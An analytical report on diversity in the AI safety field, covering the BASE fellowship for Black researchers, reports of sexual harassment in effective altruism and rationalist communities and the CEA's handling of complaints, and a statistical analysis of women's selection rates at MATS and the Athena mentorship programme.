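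### A fellowship for Black researchers

Lawrence Wagner, a former research manager at MATS, founded Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) in autumn 2025. Its main programme is a part-time, remote fellowship for people from the Black and African diaspora, covering safety, governance and security. Black in AI, a separate organisation, supports people across the whole of AI. Its *our work* page lists travel grants, summer research, a programme for postdocs and help with applying to graduate school.

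BASE makes several arguments for a dedicated fellowship. It expects researchers with similar backgrounds to overlook the same risks. It thinks an international treaty on AI would need experts from Africa and Latin America. It also calls its counterfactual impact "extremely high", arguing that its recruits are outside the usual networks, would struggle to get funding elsewhere, and might otherwise take jobs making AI more capable.

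The argument about networks has some support. Within about two months of its launch, BASE had more than 400 expressions of interest in the fellowship and over 50 applications from mentors. Those interested in the fellowship evidently either hadn't found a suitable programme or wanted this one as well. Nobody knows how many of them would have got into safety research anyway. BASE also had good connections from the start, since two of its three founders had worked at MATS and a co-director of MATS is one of its advisers.

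BASE originally planned to take 20 to 40 fellows in spring 2026 for four weeks of training and eight weeks of mentored research. The budget was $350,950, including $144,000 to pay 30 fellows $20 an hour for 20 hours a week. BASE raised only about $15,000 over twelve months, according to its later funding request, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, and $10,000 of that came from the same MATS co-director. It still ran a first cohort, and twenty of its fellows worked through the curriculum of ARENA, the London programme for engineers.

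The second cohort started in September 2026 and lasts 13 weeks. According to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026), applicants submit a CV and a statement, take a coding test or a written work test, and then apply to individual mentors, who choose their fellows. The process is much like that at MATS, but fellows don't have to move to Berkeley or London or give up a job. However, they get less of their mentors' time. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised the mentor's role as about one hour a week from 19 October to 18 December, or roughly nine hours in all.

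BASE also teaches the ARENA curriculum on its own, as a 12-week online weekend course for up to 20 people. One participant with a full-time job praised the slower pace. BASE plans to start a 16-week version with some in-person teaching in February 2027, and it has asked for $50,000 for computing power, teaching assistants and small stipends across both courses.

BASE deserves credit for setting targets before it had any fellows. It wanted at least 80% to finish, 70% to complete a project and publish something about it, and 60% to move on to a job, an internship or another fellowship. The later funding request, written after the first cohort's training, does not report results for any of these targets. Reporting the three percentages would take very little effort and would give funders far more information than the number of people who joined the Slack channel.

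*Whose Safety?* is one public product of the fellowship. Silva, a BASE fellow based in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, did most of the research during the programme. In this case, bringing in someone from outside the usual hubs led to a paper on a subject that safety researchers rarely study. But a fellowship with BASE's mission is likely to attract people who already want to study race, so it may have given Silva the time and support to write the paper without changing what Silva wanted to work on.

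## Reports of sexual harassment and how the community responded

In February and March 2023, TIME and Bloomberg reported that women in effective altruism and in the Bay Area circles around AI safety had experienced sexual misconduct. Harassment can do unusual damage to a career in AI safety because a newcomer's mentors, funders, housemates and partners often come from the same small network. Nobody has reliable figures on how common harassment is in the field, or whether it is more common than in similar fields.

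### What the press reported

TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct that ranged from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Much of it took place in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad. TIME checked the accounts against documents and screenshots from the time, and with other people involved and people the women had told soon afterwards. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations control the best jobs.

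In several of the stories, the man had some influence over the woman's career. One woman was 22 and starting out in AI research when she met a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She says he told her over a meal that "pedophilic relationships" between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge, and she felt he was grooming her. Another woman flew to Britain for a job interview that an influential man had arranged, and was surprised to learn she would be staying in his home. She says that when she arrived, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. Others described pressure to join polyamorous relationships, sometimes from men who controlled opportunities they wanted. TIME acknowledged that many people, including many women, enter such relationships willingly.

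Some of the women found the reaction to their complaints as upsetting as the misconduct. Two women accused the co-leader of a San Francisco house where effective altruists and AI researchers lived. The other residents used a shared document to debate how likely he was to be guilty. One of the women remembers a mediator saying that the worst possible outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that they should never go to the police. The man denied the allegations, and the mediator said that TIME's sources had misrepresented her.

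Bloomberg's article covered the rationalists, a community centred on LessWrong that overlaps with effective altruism and AI safety. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023), a forum post, quotes the article's account of a woman who had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders. When she asked about the stories, her peers dismissed the misconduct as a minor flaw compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher, accused him of sexual misconduct and filed a police report. Her peers' argument is bad even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe, because it accounts for the work the accused man might do but not the work lost when women leave.

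The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, replied to TIME through its employee responsible for community wellbeing. She acknowledged that harassment had occurred and said she received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. But she questioned whether the movement was to blame, because some of the accused had only attended an event years earlier and because it was hard to distinguish a problem in the community from one in the Bay Area. Her argument is fair when applied to the overall numbers, but weaker for cases where a man's power over a woman came from his position in the movement.

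### How turning someone down can cost a newcomer a mentor

The clearest account of the effect on careers is a comment on the EA Forum, posted when Athena (2023), a mentorship programme for women, announced its launch there. A woman who had worked full-time in AI safety for five years wrote that when she was looking for mentors, it felt for a while as if every senior researcher she approached tried to date her instead, "then avoided me after I turned them down, which has had serious career consequences". She said most of these interactions were respectful and became a problem only because they happened so systematically.

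Each of these men may have thought he was behaving well, since he asked politely, accepted her answer and then kept his distance to avoid awkwardness. But she lost a potential supervisor who could have introduced her to employers and given her a reference for fellowships such as MATS. In a research area with only five or six possible supervisors, losing three could force a newcomer to change topic or leave the field.

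Another commenter in the thread pointed out that an unequal gender ratio makes harassment worse. If one man in 20 made an unwanted advance to a female colleague each year, a field with equal numbers of men and women would have five advances for every 100 women. With nine men for every woman, the ratio AE Studio found among alignment researchers, the same behavior would lead to 45. The real effect is probably smaller, because men who meet fewer women have fewer opportunities, but recruiting more women should still reduce the number of advances each woman receives.

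Shared housing and funding add to the risk. A woman who rejects a housemate may have to move out, and if he also advises a funder, she may worry about her next grant. Reporting harassment could threaten both her home and her income, so she would have good reason to keep quiet.

The same researcher was often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, and very often the only woman there who wasn't married to one of the men. This didn't bother her, but she thought it could put other women off. By late 2023 she had noticed much more gender diversity among people who had joined in the previous two years than among those who had joined at least five years earlier.

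### How CEA handled complaints

CEA's community health team takes complaints about people in effective altruism and can keep someone out of its events. The employee who spoke to TIME had explained in 2022 that she weighed the harm to an accused person if a complaint was wrong against the harm to others if it was right, and that she tried to keep restrictions as private as possible. This privacy protects people who are falsely accused, but it also means a newcomer choosing a mentor can't find out whether someone has already complained about that person.

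The team's most closely examined case concerned a man on the board of Effective Ventures, the two charities that then housed CEA. TIME had described him without naming him, and he resigned in February 2023. The boards hired a law firm to investigate and published their conclusions the following year. They found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that this upset several of them. He had continued after a member of the community health team told him his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards also found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop, though he said this finding confused him. He accepted that his actions had been wrong and harmful.

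The boards banned him for two years from jobs, events and membership of coworking spaces run by Effective Ventures. The ban ended in February 2025. After that, he would still need the boards' permission to attend overnight events or rejoin a coworking space. But Effective Ventures was already splitting into independent organisations, which could set their own rules and wouldn't know all the facts. A newcomer's protection therefore depends on which organisation runs the event or office.

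The boards also found that the community health team had made important, though unintentional, mistakes. The person handling the complaints was a friend of the accused, and the team had no clear policy on when to inform the boards, who learned of his conduct only after TIME's article. The team has since assigned more than one caseworker to most cases, made it easier for caseworkers to hand off cases involving friends, and started work on a system to detect multiple complaints about the same person.

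In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published in February 2026, a former employee describes a later case at CEA itself. A colleague wrote a document containing a sexualised account of her rape, which had nothing to do with work, and sent it to senior staff, including the chief executive. At least 11 people at an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. The community health team offered to help, but CEA treated the document as a personnel matter and took no action to protect her for about nine months.

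A woman working at CEA filed a complaint about a document that a man in her office had written. Outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment. CEA still expected her to work in the same office as the man, so she resigned and appealed to the board. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The man then left, and CEA hired an experienced personnel manager. The chief executive apologised publicly. He said managers had focused on complaints about a colleague that were also in the document, and that they should have investigated sooner.

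CEA also adopted a policy on professional and personal interactions. The former employee thinks it is ineffective because the managers who ignored the document were already required to act under the old rules. She has a point, since a new rule is of little use if managers don't follow it. A better safeguard would be an outside contact whom staff could approach without going through their managers. Fellowships could offer fellows a similar contact for concerns about mentors.

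The community health team has also handled some reports well. In *My experience with the Community Health team*, a woman recalls an incident when she was 21 and not yet closely involved in effective altruism. Her partner reported it, the team took them seriously, and the report helped the team track a pattern of behaviour. She stayed in the movement and later worked on its conferences. She thinks it would have been easy to leave, so the team's response may be why she stayed.

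CEA has never published its main research on women's experiences. In February 2023, *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people in effective altruism* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023) announced a study that would draw on surveys, conference feedback and complaints. The team was open to finding either that things were "really bad" or that no major changes were needed. They carried out interviews, wrote a long internal report and shared recommendations with some organisations, but did not publish a summary, citing bureaucratic reasons. CEA also requested a separate survey on harassment, announced that December in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023). Its results don't appear to be public either.

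### What a survey of AI workplaces found

The best published survey, a 2025 pilot study by Abdulsalam and colleagues, covers AI as a whole. It ran from November 2023 to March 2024. Of the 796 people who completed the questionnaire, 384 said they had experienced microaggressions (subtle slights or acts of bias) because they belonged to an underrepresented group. Based on the counts, more than half of the women and people of other genders reported this, compared with about 30% of the men.

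Most respondents were satisfied with their employer overall, but 19% had thought about leaving at least several times a year for reasons related to diversity and inclusion. Women and people of other minority genders made up 77% of this group and 70% of the whole sample, a difference that could be due to chance. The results were clearer for the 92 people with a disability or chronic condition, who reported worse experiences than their colleagues. Nearly half of them weren't comfortable discussing their difficulties with their employer.

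Fear of retaliation for reporting misconduct was among the more common complaints. The questionnaire had four questions about how employers handle misconduct, but none of the four was about whether the respondent had experienced sexual harassment. In an optional comment box, three people mentioned retaliation for reporting misconduct or harassment. These comments can't be used to estimate how common such retaliation is, because nobody asked the other 793 respondents about it.

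About 60% of this self-selected sample were women. The researchers used gift cards and games to attract men and other majority groups, but people with bad experiences may have been keener to take part, so both the totals and the gap between men and women could be too high. The published results also don't separate safety researchers from everyone else in AI.

### Whether the problem is worse than elsewhere

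*EA sexual harassment* (2026), a forum post, argues that there is no good evidence that effective altruism is unusually bad for sexual harassment. CEA's team reported 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and the writer judged that between three and six clearly involved sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is 0.03% to 0.13% a year. At Harvard, Stanford and MIT, between 0.6% and 2% of people report misconduct each year, and 0.09% to 0.17% become involved in a formal investigation.

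These figures measure how often people complain, which can differ greatly from how often harassment occurs. The writer cites Durham University in England, which rose to or near the top of British rankings for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier. Students also spend most of their time at their universities, which have well-known offices for complaints, while many effective altruists see each other only at occasional events.

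A woman who replied to the post gave a better reason to doubt the low rate. She had received inappropriate attention, such as flirtatious messages or intrusive questions, at more than half of the roughly ten effective altruism conferences she had attended, but couldn't recall anything similar at about 20 other professional conferences. She had reported none of these incidents, partly because each seemed minor and partly because the events mixed work with socialising, which left her unsure of the rules. CEA's count would therefore not include them. She thought things had improved in recent years.

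Other women have had the opposite experience. One who works in Washington wrote that groping by drunk older men was normal at work events there. When something similar happened at an AI policy event linked to effective altruism, the organisers were more helpful than she would have expected elsewhere. The researcher in the Athena thread also found AI safety much less overtly hostile to women than neighbouring communities she had known. *On sexism in the effective altruism community* describes the movement as neither particularly sexist nor particularly free of sexism.

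These accounts are compatible because the women compare the field with different places and describe different behaviour. AI safety could have less groping than Washington politics and more unwanted flirtation than an ordinary academic conference. The researcher in the Athena thread described little overt hostility but a damaging number of advances, which is probably the best guess for the field as a whole.

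Survey data don't show whether sexual harassment is more common in effective altruism than elsewhere. In a survey by the blog Slate Star Codex, 18% of women who identified as effective altruists said they had been sexually harassed at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20% of the other women. But the 18% includes women harassed before they joined the movement, and the blog's other readers are not representative of women in general.

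Even counting known cases is difficult, because the community has no clear boundary. One campaigner claimed to have identified 30 incidents of rape or abuse with strong ties to effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that it knew of no connection between the movement and most of the people she had raised concerns about. It barred the four who might have been involved from attending its events. The boundary is even less clear for AI safety, since many researchers aren't effective altruists and would take a complaint to their university or employer.

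An anonymous survey could provide a usable estimate of how common sexual harassment is if it asked about specific behaviour and included people who had left. Economists have surveyed their own profession this way. Fellowships are well placed to run such a survey in AI safety because they have contact details for former fellows and, unlike CEA, for many rejected applicants who never joined the community. If they used the economists' questions, the results could be compared directly with those from economics, another male-dominated field.

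## Women who apply to the MATS fellowship

MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, has published how many men and women apply and how many of each pass selection. The figures mostly support the explanation that there are few women because few apply, rather than because mentors turn them down. Women's share of applicants rose from about 18% in winter 2023–24 to 31% in summer 2026, and since late 2024 about 8% of both men and women have passed selection.

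Most of the figures come from MATS (2026), 31 working documents dated 10 May that MATS produced to help design selection for its next cohort. MATS also ran the selection they analyse, and nobody outside the organisation has checked them.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Fellows at MATS join a "stream", which is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors used to review all the applications to their own streams, and an applicant's chances depended heavily on which mentor they chose. According to MATS, acceptance rates in winter 2023–24 ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors. MATS added some central review for cohort 9.0, and for cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, it reviewed every application centrally before any mentor saw it.

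In the first stage of the new process, 2,203 people described their background and motivation and chose one or more of five tracks: empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 90% passed.

The second stage was much more selective, removing 1,187 people, about 60% of those who had passed the first. Language models scored each person's materials against written rubrics and, in the empirical track, combined the marks into a single score.

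The remaining 804 applied to particular streams. Mentors reviewed these applicants, often with interviews or work tests, and ranked the 189 they wanted. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. In the end, 108 accepted.

A few applicants advanced despite low scores. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 23 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor with his own selection process. Fourteen of them failed the second stage, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14. Mentors ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed that stage and had no special route. Nanda may have seen ability that the score didn't reflect, since he had watched these people work. But a route like this favours people who have already had the chance to train with a mentor, and MATS hasn't published how many of the 23 were women.

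### More women apply

Women made up about 18% of applicants, 20% of fellows and 8% of mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, based on the ratios of men to women that MATS published in 2024 (4.6 to 1, 4 to 1 and 12 to 1). The cohort had 429 applicants, 63 fellows and 23 mentors. If everyone gave a gender, roughly 77 women applied, 12 or 13 became fellows, and about two of the mentors were women. The selection rate would then be 16% for women and 14% for men, a difference of one or two fellows.

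For summer 2024, there were only 2.6 male applicants for each female applicant, which made women 28% of the total. A jump of ten percentage points in half a year is surprising, and the figure is uncertain. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* leaves that cohort out, on the grounds that MATS collected no demographic data for it. MATS must have had some answers, because it once analysed 719 applicants from summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 who had shared their gender. But 517 winter applicants shared theirs, which leaves only about 200 from the summer, when 1,184 people applied. With so few answers, chance alone makes the size of the jump uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

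The next four cohorts are better documented. Women were 24% of the applicants who gave a gender in cohort 7.0 (winter 2024–25), 27% in 8.0 (summer 2025), 29% in 9.0 (winter 2025–26) and 31% in 10.0. This seven-point rise has a margin of error of about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. MATS describes the change as modest, which is fair from one cohort to the next, but since winter 2023–24 the ratio has fallen from 4.6 men for every woman to 2.1.

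Whether 31% is a lot depends on who could have applied. It is well above the 22% that Abdulsalam and colleagues cite for women's share of the AI field, but that comparison is imperfect because many MATS applicants are students, and some want to work on policy and come from outside AI. The Royal Society (2025), which funds early-career scientists in Britain, compares the share of women among its fellowship applicants with an estimate of their share among everyone eligible. Women are 42% of the eligible researchers but 27% of the applicants to its University Research Fellowships. They are 75% of the applicants to its Dorothy Hodgkin Fellowships, which have a reputation for flexibility.

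MATS has no such estimate, and would struggle to make one, since it accepts adults from any country and background. The Royal Society's second figure is more useful for MATS, because it suggests that a fellowship's terms can greatly change who applies. MATS expects 40 hours a week, usually in person. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, it can reduce this to 20 hours for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities, but not for anyone in the United States on the J-1 visa that it sponsors. Whether a fellow can work remotely depends mainly on the mentor. A parent reading these terms could reasonably conclude that the fellowship isn't meant for them and not apply, so the figures would not include them.

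### Men's and women's chances

The table gives results for all applicants who said they were a man or a woman. In cohort 10.0, "passed" means the applicant received an offer or a waitlist place. The last column is the women's rate minus the men's, in percentage points, with a 95% margin of error.

| Cohort | Women among applicants who gave a gender | Men who passed | Women who passed | Difference |
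|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 126 of 517 (24%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | +2.9 ± 6.1 |
| 8.0 | 228 of 845 (27%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | −1.8 ± 3.6 |
| 9.0 | 205 of 700 (29%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | +0.9 ± 4.9 |
| 10.0 | 430 of 1,373 (31%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | −1.3 ± 3.0 |
| All four | 989 of 3,435 (29%) | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) | 77 of 989 (7.8%) | −0.4 ± 2.0 |

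Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in two, and each difference is small enough to be chance. Combining the cohorts gives a more precise comparison. In total, 77 of 989 women (7.79%) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.16%) passed, so the women's rate was 0.38 percentage points lower.

The margin of error comes from the standard error of a difference between two proportions. For each group, multiply the share who passed by the share who didn't and divide by the number of applicants, then add the two results and take the square root:

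√(0.0779 × 0.9221 / 989 + 0.0816 × 0.9184 / 2,376) ≈ 0.0102

The standard error of the difference is 1.02 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.0 points (1.96 × 1.02). The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.4 points against women to 1.6 points in their favour.

If women had passed at the same rate as men, 81 would have succeeded instead of 77. Calculating this cohort by cohort, to allow for some rounds being more competitive, also gives 81. The plausible range for the effect of selection runs from about 24 fewer places for women over the four cohorts to about 16 more.

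These numbers rule out a selection process that passes women at half the rate of men, or at one and a half times the rate, but not one with a moderate bias. The women's rate could be about a quarter lower than the men's, or nearly a quarter higher. A disadvantage of a quarter would matter a great deal to the women concerned, and MATS would need several more cohorts of this size to detect it reliably.

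In MATS 7.0 and 8.0, mentors reviewed every application and were probably still mostly men. Across the two cohorts, women passed at a rate of 7.3% and men at 7.5%, so there is no sign that mentors strongly favoured applicants like themselves, as Tint suggests professors may do. The data are too noisy to rule out a weak preference.

The central review doesn't seem to have changed much either. Before 10.0, women's combined rate was 0.3 points higher than men's, and in 10.0 it was 1.3 points lower, a change of 1.6 points with a margin of error of four. MATS says the new review was partly blinded and produced no dramatic shift in outcomes by gender. That is true, but the data don't rule out a fairly large shift. MATS hasn't published the results by gender for each stage, which would be more informative than the totals because the language models' scoring removed far more people than the mentors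 did.

### Missing answers and other weaknesses

The table excludes about 40% of applicants because it lacks usable gender data for them. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 5,838 completed applications in the four cohorts, of which only 3,435 have usable gender data. The missing share was 41% in cohort 7.0, 42% in 8.0, 46% in 9.0 and 38% in 10.0.

Women would make up 27% of all MATS 10.0 applicants if 20% of those with no recorded gender were women, and 35% if 40% were. The upward trend in women's share is more reliable than the exact figures, because the share of applicants with no recorded gender didn't rise or fall steadily as women's share grew.

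The missing answers are a bigger problem for selection rates. Of the 189 people who passed in 10.0, 82 gave no gender. About 830 applicants gave no gender, so their pass rate was 9.9%, compared with 7.8% for those who did answer. If women were 31% of these 830 applicants but only 15 of the 82 who passed, the rates for the whole cohort would be 6.6% for women and 9.6% for men. A three-point gap is therefore possible, although there is no particular reason to expect such a lopsided split, and applicants answered the demographic questions in the first stage, before they knew their results.

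About 26% of the people who applied to MATS 10.0 had applied before, so some people appear in the pooled figures more than once, which makes the margin of error a little too small. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

Returning applicants could also distort the comparison between men and women. Since women's share has been growing, women are probably more likely than men to be applying for the first time. If 20% of the women and 29% of the men in 10.0 were returning, and men and women with the same application history did equally well, men would still come out 0.8 points ahead without any bias, twice the gap in the pooled figures. MATS has each applicant's gender and application history, so it could easily compare first-time women with first-time men.

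The outcome measure also varies between cohorts. For 7.0 and 8.0, MATS used acceptance as a stand-in for clearing the mentors' bar. Without those cohorts, 8.0% of women and 8.6% of men cleared the bar, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the stand-in doesn't explain the result. For 10.0, a third of the people who passed were on the waiting list, and MATS hasn't said whether women were more likely than men to be on it.

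None of the comparisons adjusts for qualifications. MATS could compare men and women with similar scores, but if the rubrics undervalue the experience that women tend to have, this would make an unfair process look fair. A better check would use the ratings that mentors give fellows during the programme. If selectors held women to a higher standard, the women who got in should do better on average than the men. MATS already has ratings for well over 200 fellows in MATS 7.0 to 9.0. Mentors can also be biased, so this wouldn't settle the question, but it would be a much stronger test than comparing pass rates.

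The documents contain some clear mistakes. MATS writes that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree has grown, but in its own figures the share fell from 44% in cohort 6.0 to 35% in cohort 10.0. The percentages for education levels in cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%. The gender counts have no obvious errors of this kind, and the gender percentages match them.

Seven of 70 non-binary applicants passed, a rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 19%. MATS also compared outcomes for the six largest racial groups, but warns that most of these groups are small and that many people's race is missing in cohort 9.0. If four of 50 applicants in a group passed, the confidence interval would run from 3% to 19%, so a group could have half the average chance of selection without anyone being able to tell. The data therefore can't show whether Black applicants, for example, are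 selected fairly. Pooling the cohorts, as for gender, would help somewhat.

MATS should also monitor how women do on the tests it has introduced since. According to MATS, the first stage of applications for winter 2027 includes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Men do better on average at some spatial tasks, such as mentally rotating objects, so a test like this could lower women's pass rate without helping mentors much to predict who will do good research.

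### Interpretability and governance

Among the 719 applicants whose research interests MATS compared, men leaned most towards interpretability and women towards governance. MATS attributes this to their different backgrounds. It puts men at about 80% of software engineers and physicists and 60% of mathematicians, and women at about 60% of people in the humanities. This explanation is plausible, but MATS didn't compare men and women with the same background. A simple test would be whether women with physics degrees are as keen on interpretability as men with physics degrees.

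Women can be more likely than men to choose governance and still be a minority of the people interested in it. With about three men for every woman in the pool, as in cohort 7.0, women would have to be three times as likely as men to choose a topic to make up half of those interested in it. Similarly, men were 70% of the authors on fairness in Tint's data and 66% of those on ethics.

These interests affect women's chances of a place, because some tracks are harder to enter. In MATS 10.0, 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track received offers, compared with 5.4% in technical governance and 3.8% in policy and strategy. Many people chose more than one track, so the groups overlap. If women and men had the same chance within every track, but the share of women choosing policy instead of empirical research were 20 points higher than the share of men, women's overall offer rate would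 be about half a point lower than men's.

In that case, blinding reviewers to gender would not narrow the gap. MATS could close it by finding more policy mentors, though they have been hard to recruit. Before summer 2024, MATS approached 25 governance and policy researchers, and seven were interested.

### Why the applicants changed when the mentors were men

Male mentors at MATS outnumbered female mentors twelve to one in winter 2023–24, yet women's share of applicants rose in the next round, in 2024. The shortage of female mentors evidently didn't prevent this rise, but it may have discouraged some women from applying and so slowed it.

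It is also unclear whether the mentors are still so heavily male. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 57 mentors for that summer, and MATS planned for 100 in summer 2026, more than four times as many as in winter 2023–24. MATS doesn't seem to have published a newer ratio. If there were still twelve men for every woman, 100 mentors would include about eight women. MATS's website has biographies of its current mentors, so someone could make a rough count from the pronouns in an afternoon.

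MATS has published an account of how it selects mentors, but the section on mentor demographics gives figures only for research areas, not gender. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have 80. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the applications. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least seven out of ten, and took some rated between five and seven to broaden the range of research. It calls this system a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. If women are still scarce among mentors, people outside MATS cannot tell whether few women apply or the advisers rate them lower.

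The mentors' gender also matters after selection, because a fellow can lose her mentor over an unwanted advance. Research managers on the MATS staff meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. This gives most fellows a second person to talk to, and the managers should notice if a mentor stops turning up.

Higher pay can't be what attracted more women. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, just before women's share rose, and in summer 2026 it paid $1,250 a week, or about $31 an hour. Winter 2027 will be a better test of whether money matters, because the stipend rises to $19,200 for twelve weeks, or $40 an hour.

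A change in research topics is a more plausible explanation. Interpretability featured in 52% of the fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24, and MATS planned to reduce its dominance and support governance mentors. Four governance mentors joined in summer 2024. Given what men and women say they want to study, this should have brought in more women, but it probably doesn't explain the whole increase. At most 37% of the applicants to 10.0 chose one of the two governance tracks. If the rest of the pool were still 18% women, as in winter 2023–24, the governance applicants would have to be at least 54% women for women to make up 31% of all applicants. That is possible, but it would be a remarkably large difference between tracks, so the technical tracks have probably attracted more women as well.

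MATS has also become far better known. Applications rose from 429 in winter 2023–24 to over 2,200 in summer 2026. Early applicants probably came mostly from effective altruism and forums such as LessWrong, where men are overrepresented, and later ones from a wider public. Women's share has tended to move with the number of applications. Both rose in summer 2024, fell the following winter, and rose in summer 2025 and summer 2026. In winter 2025–26, however, applications fell and women's share rose. Four matches out of five could easily be luck, but wider reach fits the evidence better than the other explanations. It would explain why the share rose without any special effort to recruit women.

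MATS could find out whether advertising in more places attracts more women by asking applicants where they first heard of the programme and comparing the answers of men and women. If more women are coming through university mailing lists or friends while the numbers from forums stay flat, the wider advertising is working. Smaller programmes could also use the answers to decide where to spend their advertising money.

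## Athena, a mentorship programme for women

Athena is a small mentorship programme for women who want to do AI safety research. Its founder, Claire Short, a former MATS fellow, announced it on the EA Forum in late 2023 and ran the first round, with 13 fellows, in early 2024. Trials in economics and the technology industry are good evidence that mentoring helps women's careers. The evidence that recruiting women improves the research is much weaker, but the case for Athena doesn't depend on that claim.

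### How the programme works

Athena's announcement invited applications from women and people of other marginalised genders who had some experience of research or technical work in industry. They could be new to alignment or in the early stages of working on it, and Short encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply. Applicants answered questions online and then interviewed with Short and another safety researcher. Some also spoke to a possible mentor.

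The first round combined a week together in Oxford with two months of remote research under a mentor. Fellows were to meet their mentors for an hour a week, a total of eight or nine hours, which is about as much as BASE offers. In its sign-up form for mentors, Athena asks for slightly less, a conversation every week or two about the fellow's research question, methods and results. It also asks mentors to introduce fellows to other researchers where that would help. These introductions may be more useful than the advice for a fellow who knows nobody in the field.

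Twelve mentors and 13 fellows took part, according to Athena's later funding request for a second round. Two more people joined as "retreat fellows". Including visiting speakers, more than 25 people came to Oxford. Short did all the planning herself.

Athena helped with travel for people who couldn't otherwise afford the retreat, but it doesn't seem to have paid a stipend. A week in Oxford is far easier to arrange than twelve weeks in Berkeley. But in a later round, Athena also asked for at least 20 hours a week for research, which few people could manage alongside a full-time job.

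Athena's budget was small by the standards of the field. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme, gave part of what Short had asked for. Athena's first appeal on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, was for the rest, which would bring more people to the retreat and pay those who had been organising it. Short's account on the site records $20,000 for the first round and $8,000 for the second. By comparison, MATS paid each of its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend.

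It is unclear whether Athena still runs. Short planned a second round for early 2025 that would add governance, but had no funding for it when she wrote the request. The next record of the programme is an advert, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, for a ten-week round with a deadline of 25 August 2025. Athena's description for applicants, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women*, gives dates of 14 October to 22 December, with the retreat in November. It doesn't include a year, but the dates fit the advert. Athena hasn't published the number of fellows in this round, and it doesn't appear to have advertised one for 2026.

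### Four arguments and the studies behind them

Short gave four reasons for a women's programme. She argued that the culture of alignment drives away qualified women, who may face bias, isolation, heavier duties at home and unwanted advances from male colleagues. She also argued that diverse teams produce more innovative research, that women benefit from women-only settings, and that governments will need advice on AI from a wider range of experts.

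She based the claim about culture mainly on her own interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, which she doesn't seem to have published. She cited four sources for the other three claims. A commenter called Larks read all four and concluded that they had "very little scientific merit".

The source for the benefits of diverse teams was a 2014 article in *National Geographic*. It describes male researchers who neglected women's needs, for example when testing drugs and seat belts, and suggests that female scientists helped to correct this. Larks accepted the examples but doubted that they were relevant to alignment. Drugs can work differently in women's bodies, but a language model has no sex, so knowing more about women does not obviously help someone find out how it stores facts.

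Two studies from 2008 were meant to show the value of women-only settings. In the first, by Cox and Fisher, seven women on a software engineering course worked as a group, enjoyed it and got better marks than the all-male groups, but a single group of seven could do well for many reasons. The second, by Kahveci, covered 74 participants in a programme for women in science, who liked it and said it made them more likely to continue. Larks pointed out that neither study had a control group or random assignment, and that in both the researcher took part in what she was studying. The only change of degree subject that Kahveci described in any detail was from biology to exercise physiology, which is weak evidence that the programme recruited scientists.

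On policy, Short quoted a web page by the charity Oxfam, which said that countries with more women in public decision-making get better laws for women, children and families. The page linked to no research. Even if the statement is true, it is about elected politicians, and most of the people Athena trains will never hold elected office.

Larks was right about all four sources. Short replied that she regretted giving the papers so much prominence, since she had meant them as extra background and not as proof. Larks would not have objected if she had simply said that some women like women-only programmes and that offering one would help with recruitment.

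Several supporters thought she had overlooked a better argument, which one of them put as "we need everyone we can get". If capable women stay away from AI safety because they feel unwelcome, the field loses their work, which is a serious loss even if women and men would do the same research. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe can accept this argument. It doesn't depend on a theory about how women think, so it doesn't depend on the dozen women in AE Studio's survey either.

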